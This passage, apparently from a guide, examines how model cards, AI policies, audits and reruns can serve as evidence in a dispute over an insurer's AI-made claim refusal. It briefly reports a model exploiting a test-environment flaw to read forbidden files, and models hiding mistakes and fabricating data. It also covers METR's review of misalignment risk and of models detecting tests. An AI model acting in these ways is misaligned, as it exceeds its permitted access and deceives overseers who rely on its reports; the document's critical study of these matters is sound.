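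In an older study, published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues covered a much wider range of developers by analyzing 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A complainant would look in the limitations and evaluation sections for a known weakness or a missing test. A blank section there is weak evidence about the model, since it may mean only that nobody completed the documentation.

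### Documentation duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires some of this documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report with each new model that gives its release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These details can help a handler match a model to a date or spot a use outside its scope. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, but those summaries have little bearing on a routine matter such as a burst pipe.

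In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a standard form for this. Its signatories also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. This could help in a slow dispute, because the version in use on the day of the refusal should still exist. The insurer's supplier builds on the model, so it could ask for the relevant parts, but the Code gives the insurer's customer no such right.

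Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies on the Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so the Code did not necessarily cause the difference.

The United States may also get a voluntary standard. In July 2026, NIST published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be final. It then plans to submit the text to international standards bodies. The word "shall" in the draft marks what an organisation has to do to claim conformity and creates no legal duty.

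The draft leaves out whole AI systems because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature. It defines a model as the architecture and the parameters, which excludes the filters that check a model's output. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model by that definition, since they have the same weights, and the safeguards that distinguish them would fall outside its documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge the difficulty and ask reviewers how to include such components without documenting everything else. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had already asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

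The advice on keeping documents current also suits buyers better than complainants. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that documentation presented as current match the latest version of a model, and that organisations consider whether and how to keep older documents available. A buyer needs the latest documentation, but a customer who complains in November about a refusal in May needs the documentation that was current in May. A developer could take that down and still follow the draft guidance.

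In their draft, Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less thorough than those that organisations prepare for customers, partners and regulators. If the public card has no test on scanned invoices, the insurer could ask the supplier whether a fuller version has one.

### Whether cards were ever meant as incident evidence

A defender of model cards could fairly object that they were not designed to explain incidents. The NIST draft mostly discusses how documentation helps people find a model, judge whether it suits their purpose and build on it. Developers also have other ways to report incidents. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future. It would be unreasonable to criticise a card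 for leaving out the insurance claim of 14 October, which the developer probably doesn't know about.

In practice, a model card can also report a single incident. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes how a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment during outside testing to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It could report the incident because the partner had observed it, and the passage is evidence only about that incident.

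The objection also considers only what cards were designed for, but people also use them for other purposes. Mitchell and colleagues hoped from the start that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies. Kawakami and colleagues point out that technology companies first used documents of this kind to record their own development work, and that the documents are becoming part of how companies show that they comply with regulation. An insurer that encloses the card with its reply to a complaint is using it as evidence about an incident, whatever the developer intended.

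The insurer is right to cite the card if it wants to explain why it chose the model or show that it designed its checks around the published weaknesses. The card is also directly relevant if the customer alleges that the model was unsuitable for insurance work. But the supplier's 97% cannot show whether this refusal was correct.

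## Reading an organisation's AI policy

An AI policy can establish that a duty existed, who held it, and what standard to judge their conduct by. It is very weak evidence that anyone carried out the duty in a particular case. The insurer wrote its rule on reviewing refusals before the claim of 14 May arrived, and the wording would be the same if every claims officer had ignored it.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama used a law firm's AI policy as a standard for judging conduct. Lawyers at the firm, Butler Snow, had filed two motions in 2025 with five citations that ChatGPT had made up. According to the sanctions order, the firm had required written permission for legal research with ChatGPT since June 2023, along with full checks of the results. Matthew Reeves, the partner who added the citations, admitted that he had broken this policy.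 The judge counted the firm's rules and warnings against Reeves, whose conduct she found "tantamount to bad faith", and in favour of the firm, which she did not sanction. She learned what Reeves had done from the lawyers' written declarations and a hearing, not from the policy.

She also sanctioned two colleagues who hadn't known ChatGPT was used, because they had made no effort to check motions that carried their names. Lawyers had a duty to check their motions long before AI. The rule that matters in a dispute may therefore be outside the AI policy, so the insurer's complaints handler should also read the claims manual.

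### From the rule to the evidence

The handler first needs the version in force on the day in question, which may not be the one on the staff website. Butler Snow issued its first rule by email in June 2023, added another in January 2025 for the legal research tool CoCounsel, and had a fuller policy in draft when the false citations came to light. Afterwards it promised a protocol for checking every citation before filing. Anyone who judged the lawyers' conduct in May 2025 by that protocol would be applying a rule that the firm adopted because of their mistake. Similarly, if the insurer began requiring written reasons from reviewers in September, a file from May without reasons does not breach the policy.

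The next step is to identify the rule that applied to the person, tool and decision in question. At Butler Snow, a lawyer needed written permission to use ChatGPT for research, but practice group leaders did not. The responsible lawyer had to verify CoCounsel's output. The insurer's rule covers refusals, and the handler may have to decide whether it also covers partial payment of a claim.

The handler then has to turn the rule into something observable. "A person must review every refusal" does not specify who must review it, when, or what they must look at. "Review" could mean at least four things, and each would leave different traces.

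| If "review" means | What should have happened on 14 May |
|---|---|
| Approving the letter | An officer pressed "approve" before the letter went out |
| Reading the output | The officer also opened the model's assessment and had time to read it |
| Checking the output | The officer also opened the customer's papers and the contract |
| Deciding the claim afresh | The officer also reached a decision of their own, with reasons |

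Butler Snow's lawyers would have passed a test based on the weaker meanings. William Cranford, who drafted and filed both motions, checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, the practice group leader, received the final draft of one motion on a Sunday evening, looked mainly at the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. Neither looked up any of the citations Reeves had added, but an email trail would have shown that both reviewed the motion after those additions.

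If the policy does not define "review", the rule's purpose is a reasonable guide to its meaning. The insurer presumably wants a person to catch the model's mistakes, and an officer who never opens the papers can catch very few of them. On that reading, "review" has to mean at least what the third row of the table describes.

Staffing can show whether the insurer could have followed its rule in that sense. With 40,000 refusals a year and about 250 working days, officers have to review 160 a day. If comparing an output with the papers takes 15 minutes, that is 40 hours of work a day, or five people doing nothing else for eight hours. An insurer with two reviewers could give each refusal only six minutes on average. Such a shortage of staff would be a serious criticism of the insurer, but the officer might still have spent half an hour on this particular claim.

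It makes sense only then to look for evidence that someone followed the rule. The evidence might be an entry in the claims software, which itself needs testing, or the officer's own account. Sometimes the output alone can prove a breach. If the refusal relies on an invoice that is not in the file, either nobody checked the refusal against the papers or somebody did so badly.

If there is no evidence either way on whether an officer reviewed the refusal, the handler should tell the customer so instead of quoting the rule. The insurer is in a worse position if its policy also required officers to record each review, because either the officer failed to make the record or the insurer failed to keep it.

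### Sullivan & Cromwell

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had to explain to a court why its AI policy had not prevented errors in a filing. The firm represented the liquidators of companies in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. On 9 April it filed an emergency motion asking the bankruptcy court in New York for provisional relief. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side of the case, noticed the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them on the evening of 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later.

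Dietderich told the court in the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al.* (2026), that the motion's errors included AI "hallucinations". He attached a three-page schedule correcting the motion and several other documents in the case. *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, a New York Times report published in The Star, gives a total of around three dozen errors, including a number of seemingly invented passages attributed to real cases, as well as wrong page numbers, volumes and dates.

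Dietderich also described the firm's strict rules. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every answer and citation they got from an AI program. The firm had a separate process for reviewing legal citations, whatever their source.

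Dietderich wrote that the lawyers preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had not caught the errors either. The first statement needs little further proof, because the manual required an independent check of every citation and a competent check would have removed the invented passages. The second is harder to interpret, because he did not say whether somebody did the review badly or nobody did it at all.

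Dietderich also did not name the AI tool or the lawyers who used it. The tool matters because the firm could make training a condition of access only for tools it controlled. If someone used a public chatbot, the training requirement may never have applied. He did not say whether those lawyers had completed the training modules, although the firm's tracking should have shown this. The schedule does not mark which of the motion's errors came from AI. Dietderich attributed some of them at least partly to manual error and believed that AI had not caused the errors in the other documents, but he did not explain how the firm had determined which errors came from AI.

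The firm promised a full review of the circumstances. In July it announced that the court had recognised the foreign insolvency proceedings on 11 June (*S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts*, 2026). Dietderich was still on the team, and the announcement does not mention the errors.

Nobody could have known from the training modules or the manual that this motion was defective. The opposing lawyers found the errors in the motion itself. Sullivan & Cromwell's policy could not show that its other filings in the case were accurate either, so the firm had to review them again. Butler Snow went further and paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, which turned up no other fabricated citations.

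### How often staff follow AI policies

The existence of a rule is weak evidence that staff followed it. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 66% had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites matching results from a 2025 global study of 48,000 respondents and gives the first figure as 44%. Only two in five employees said that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the broken rules were probably older ones, such as those on confidential information.

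A smaller survey had a similar result. HR Dive reports that 45% of 500 full-time American employees surveyed by Anagram, a security company, said they had used banned AI tools at work. People may under-report such use, and in the global study 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. The 44% and 45% figures count people who had ever broken a rule, so an officer who skipped one review in a year would count the same as one who skipped them all. The insurer's customer therefore cannot treat 44% as the chance that nobody reviewed her claim.

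Some employees do not know their employer's rules on AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 staff who answered a question about AI policy, 41 knew of none, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said that they knew the policy and followed it. Verì interviewed whoever was available and willing, and does not establish whether the company had a policy. The form also had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it. Still, the insurer could ask whether the officer on duty on 14 May knew about the rule.

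The largest study analysed what people wrote instead of asking them, but it covers academic authors, not employees. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. The estimated share of AI-written text grew at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI for writing.

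He and Bu could not distinguish text polished with AI, which many journals allow, from text generated entirely by AI. They also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to have much effect. Their method estimates the amount of AI text across a group of papers and cannot show whether a particular author used AI.

### Symbolic compliance

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) complains that lawyers' talk of AI safeguards can feel like "empty PR talk". The sociologist Lauren Edelman made a more careful version of this criticism long before generative AI. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Many created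 equal-opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not managers treated anyone differently. Edelman later argued that judges had come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance.

This is known as symbolic compliance, though the people who write the policy may sincerely believe in it. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec was more suspicious of companies' motives. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that American law reduces the liability of firms with internal compliance programmes, despite little evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct. This gives firms a reason to pay for the appearance of compliance. The same worry applies to certificates for AI management systems.

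Butler Snow escaped sanction partly because of its AI policy, even though the policy had failed. Besides the policy's text, the judge had evidence that the firm had emailed its warning to every lawyer two years earlier and had investigated thoroughly once the court raised the problem.

Policies can also change behaviour, though not always as intended. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, found that employees who worried about privacy used the tool much less than others did, but only where their organisation had no policy. Staff with a policy may have taken it as reassurance and stopped relying on their own caution. Policies also somewhat improved employees' knowledge of what happens to their data.

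He and Bu defend journals' AI policies on the grounds that the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, and those journals published two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, so the two-thirds figure is weaker support for the policies than it seems.

The better defence of policies is that they make people answerable. Reeves could not claim ignorance, because his firm had told him what to do. Edelman and Krawiec object to treating a policy as proof of good conduct, but their objection does not apply to using it as a standard for conduct.

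### Policies that software can check

Mavračić proposes to narrow the gap between rules and conduct with Policy Cards, which are policies that software can read. Each card applies to one AI agent, a system that can take actions such as making payments. Each rule on the card specifies an actor, an action and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or escalates it to a person. The card also lists the evidence that the system must log.

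In an example for a British bank, an agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if, among other conditions, the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70 and the payee is not new. If the score is 0.70 or higher, a person must approve the payment. If the customer has not passed the identity checks, the software must refuse the payment.

This would make several of the handler's steps easier. Each card has a version number and can include validity dates, so the handler can find the rule that applied on 14 May. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and an expiry date. The insurer could write a rule that a refusal letter goes out only after a named officer has opened every document and entered a decision. If the software actually blocked all other refusal letters, the letter would be evidence that an officer had done both.

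Like the "approve" button, the letter would not show that anyone had read the documents, because a condition can refer only to what software can register. The software also depends on the information it receives, so if another system wrongly marked a customer as having passed the identity checks, the log would show a payment that complied with the card.

Rules can also have gaps. Mavračić prints three payment rules, and none of them allows, denies or escalates an otherwise ordinary payment of £500 to a new payee. These rules are only a selection, so the full card may cover the case elsewhere. But the automatic checks Mavračić describes test for problems such as missing fields and inconsistent dates, and none tests for cases the rules don't cover.

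A reader also needs to know what enforces the card. Mavračić describes both separate software that blocks forbidden actions and agents that read the card, apply it to themselves and produce the evidence. If an agent misapplies a rule, it may log the action as permitted. Audits in this scheme replay logged events against the card, so they cannot find a letter that an employee typed and posted without using the system.

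The evidence may also be deleted before anyone asks for it. The bank's card sets a retention period of 90 days for logs, while another example, for a system that sorts patients by urgency, sets 365 days. Under the bank's rule, the log for 14 May could be gone by 12 August, three months before the insurer's customer complained.

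## Reading a periodic audit

An audit report is usually better evidence than a policy, because the auditors looked at some of what happened. How much it helps in a dispute about one output depends on what they looked at. The insurer's auditors checked 300 individual refusals. Other auditors calculate rates from a table of results, put test questions to a model, or ask managers about their procedures, without opening any case files.

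### What auditors examine

Outcome audits cover decisions that an organisation has already made with an AI system. The auditors usually compare rates between groups, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring tool put forward. In behavioural audits, the auditors choose the model's inputs. They might send a claims model the same claim under two different surnames and compare the results.

Audits of a management system cover how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what they do after a mistake. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read its documents and then check that staff follow them. The organisation also has to state which of the controls listed in the standard it applies and why it leaves out the rest. A certificate normally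 lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the years between.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so an insurer could be certified even if 6% of its model's refusals were wrong, provided it had assessed and dealt with that risk as the standard requires. Certifying how a company works is also different from inspecting what it makes. For example, a certified French manufacturer filled breast implants with industrial silicone. If the supplier's certificate covers only software development, it does not cover the insurer's claims department.

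Seven things are worth checking in any audit report.

| Check | Outcomes | Model behaviour | Management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Whose decisions, and at which stage | The model alone or the whole product | Which departments and AI systems |
| Version | The versions that made the decisions | The version and configuration tested | The edition of the standard and of the organisation's procedures |
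| Period | Dates of the decisions | Dates of the tests | Dates of the audit, and the certificate's expiry |
| Sample | How many decisions, and which ones are missing | How closely the test inputs resemble real ones | Which files, sites and staff |
| Access | Original data or the company's summary | With or without safeguards; text only or the model's inner workings | Documents only, or also records and interviews |
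| Criteria | A pass mark, or only a calculation | What counts as a failure | The controls that apply, and those left out |
| Independence | Who paid, and who supplied the data | Who paid, and who could block publication | Who paid, and who accredits the certification body |

Public reports often omit details about the evaluators' access and independence. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard form for such details, modelled on the model card. They scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, from both developers and outside organisations, giving each item two points for full coverage, one for minimal coverage and zero for none. The reports averaged 1.25 for coverage of what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. Thirteen reports contained nothing about access, and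 17 contained nothing about selection and payment.

The reports date from 2023 to early 2025. The scores measure only disclosure, so a careful evaluation with a terse report would score badly. Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training of the model or a new use for it. That statement would help the insurer's complaints handler rule out an audit of a model that the supplier had replaced before 14 May.

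### What a sample of 300 can show

The insurer's auditors found that a person had reviewed all 300 of the refusals they sampled. If they drew the 300 at random from the year's 40,000, and staff had skipped the review in a proportion *p* of refusals, the chance of drawing 300 reviewed ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, or about 400 refusals. So if more than 400 refusals had gone unreviewed, the auditors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same proportion, 1%.

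The true number of refusals that went out unreviewed may well be zero rather than 400, but a clean sample of this size can't rule out a few hundred. Larger samples narrow that range but take more work to review.

| Refusals checked, all of them reviewed | Unreviewed refusals there could still be (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 400 |
| 3,000 | About 40 |
| 10,000 | About 10 |
| 38,000 | 1 |

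If there were only one unreviewed refusal among the 40,000, the auditors would need to check 38,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling would save them little work.

The chance that the disputed refusal was in the sample is 300 in 40,000, or 0.75%. The handler should still ask whether it was, because the auditors' working papers may then contain a note on this claim. If it was not in the sample, the audit still makes it likely that somebody reviewed the refusal, but the chance is below 99%, because unreviewed refusals are presumably wrong more often than reviewed ones and so make up a larger share of complaints than of all refusals.

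A sample spread over a year is also a poor guide to any one day. The insurer issues about 160 refusals each working day, and a random sample of 300 from the year contains on average 1.2 from any given day. Suppose the reviewing officer was ill on 14 May and the software sent out all 160 refusals without a check. There is a 30% chance that the sample would include none of them, and the auditors would then report a perfect result for a year in which the rule failed for a whole day. They could guard against this by sampling refusals from every day, or by looking specifically at days when reviewers were away.

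This assumes that the auditors drew their sample from the right list. If they picked from refusals that had passed through the approval screen, they could not have found one that bypassed it. If the claims manager chose the files, the 1% limit does not apply. And if the audit covered 2025 but the refusal dates from May 2026, the sample could not have included it.

The handler also needs to know what the auditors accepted as a review. If an approval entry was enough, they established only that somebody pressed a button 300 times. If they had reread the papers in those 300 claims, they could have tested whether the reviewers caught the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong in 3% of refusals and the reviewers had caught none of its mistakes, the auditors would expect to find about nine wrong refusals.

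### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

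The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the highest rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for the men and 0.8 for the women. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

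A woman whom the tool rejected learns little about her own application from the ratio of 0.8. If women had advanced at the men's rate, ten more would have advanced, but the audit can't show which ten of the 60 rejected women they would have been. Even if the ratio were 1, the tool could still have misread her CV.

For tools that give scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but get interviews at very different rates.

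Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tool.

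The most common weakness was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. If the example above included 20 more applicants of unknown sex, the published impact ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their actual ratio would be 0.67, a clear disparity. If the tool advanced all 20 instead, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1, which is no disparity.

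Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios where the number of missing applicants was available. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it requires all the missing applicants to be in one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for audits that some companies presented as showing no problem.

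An audit may also be based on other employers' applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the software company HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legitimate pooling, but employers can set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a shared result may not be accurate for any one of them.

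If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. Practices varied widely, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores will tend to be similar for every group whatever the tool does, so they provide no evidence about the tool. An applicant who noticed this could fairly treat the employer as having no audit of its tool.

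In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find when the employer had first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the earlier period. Several employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. A candidate rejected in autumn 2023 who looked for the audit a year later could easily have read the wrong one, so anyone with a complaint should save a copy at once.

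Some companies still drew sweeping conclusions. One software supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

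### An audit of the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

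The gap shows how much a clean result depends on who checks. Both teams had the same public documents, but the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's auditors presumed that the department had handled other companies the same way. The 17 cases are potential breaches that still need a decision.

The department also relied on complaints to find breaches, but many complaints never reached it. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misrouted 75% of them. A low number of complaints therefore did not show that applicants were content. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants in those cases often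 did not know they had anything to complain about.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger and more structured enforcement. The firm has an interest in this because it conducts bias audits under the law. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers recheck their existing audits under privilege, which may keep the results confidential.

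Promises made after an audit also need checking. In a separate follow-up on the city's own use of AI, the Comptroller found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. City & State (2026) reports a recurring concern that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An auditor working from those reports cannot sample a tool that no agency reported.

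### An outside review of Anthropic

Auditors of the most capable AI models often have to judge an argument rather than count cases, because the harm has not happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which occurs when a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The case for low risk had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's threat modelling was sufficient. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October.

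In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

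Quoting only the agreement that risk was low leaves out the more useful half of the review. That agreement also may not last, because it rests mainly on the limits of particular models, which the next model may not share.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is a harder version of the insurer's sampling problem. The insurer can calculate that a random sample of 300 would probably have exposed a failure rate above 1%, but there is no comparable figure for how often tests would expose a misaligned model, especially one that can detect when it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment and acknowledges that its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

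Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk,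 saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

Better access can therefore leave the public with a conclusion it cannot check. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures don't replace the evidence, but they tell readers what they are taking on trust. The insurer's customer could ask for the same disclosures if the company sends her an edited audit report.

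METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and that the two organisations are too close. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He says the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. These are good reasons to be cautious about a favourable verdict from METR, but weaker reasons to doubt its criticisms, since friendship with Anthropic's staff is unlikely to lead it to invent them.

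The period an audit covers matters here, as it does for the insurer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that repeated company-wide assessments are much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. That seems right for agents that staff may use before the public can. But an incident on 14 May would still fall outside the period the *Frontier Risk Report* covered.

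### The audit society

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, examines how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to fields such as universities and medicine. Power argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that this often reassured people more than it informed them. He also argued that organisations rearranged their work to make it easier to audit, sometimes at the expense of doing it well, and that people usually responded to a scandal an audit had missed by calling for more auditing.

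Under New York City's Local Law 144, auditors examined the hiring tools, the city reviewed the auditors' summaries, and the state reviewed the city's work. After all three reviews, a rejected applicant still had no way to learn how the tool had assessed her CV.

The criticism is strongest against audits of management systems, where an organisation can do well by having good paperwork. It is weaker against audits of outcomes, because some facts, like the hiring pattern at General Motors, are visible only across many cases. If the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 100,000.

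Even New York's flawed audits turned up such patterns. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The low ratios appeared in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, but never by sex alone. An applicant who learns that a tool advanced her group much less often has a good reason to ask how it scored her, and a lawyer may have the start of a discrimination case. The Comptroller's auditors went back to the documents and found problems that an earlier check had missed, which counts against the bleakest reading of Power.

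### Continuous auditing

The insurer could replace its annual sample with software that checks every refusal as it goes out, so it would no longer need to estimate how many failures the unsampled refusals contain. If the officer was ill on 14 May, the software could alert the insurer that morning, whereas the annual sample had a 30% chance of missing the whole day. The insurer would also learn of a faulty update in time to limit the damage.

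Whether this helps the customer depends on what the software saves. Suppose it reports only a weekly rate and raises an alarm when staff have reviewed fewer than 99% of refusals. In a week with 800 refusals, eight could go out unreviewed without an alarm, including the customer's. If the software instead saves the result for each claim, the handler can look up the result from 14 May, but is then relying on a record of that particular use.

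Checking more often does not improve the test itself. Software that looks for an approval entry will accept a careless click every time, whether it checks 300 refusals a year or 40,000. It will also wrongly flag some properly reviewed refusals. If it flags 1% of them, staff will have to deal with about 400 false alarms a year and may stop taking them seriously.

People can audit continuously too. In a September 2026 passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Their tasks would include reporting incidents, so they might see a particular failure soon after it happened rather than in a summary months later. Gyges's objection still applies, because a company that grants such access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

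Someone independent would still have to test the insurer's checking software, especially if the supplier wrote it. Outside auditors could submit dummy claims, let some of the refusals skip the review, and count how many of those the software caught.

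## Running the system again

If the insurer kept few records of the claim of 14 May, its complaints handler might run the papers through the software again. This is quick, but the new output may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the claim.

### Why the answer can change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one. The pick usually involves chance, so two runs of the same request can produce different text. Setting the temperature, one of the sampling settings, to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token. The same request should then produce the same text every time, but in practice the text often still varies.

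The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Between 1 and 2, this format can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078.

| Order of addition | First step | Final result |
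|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 |

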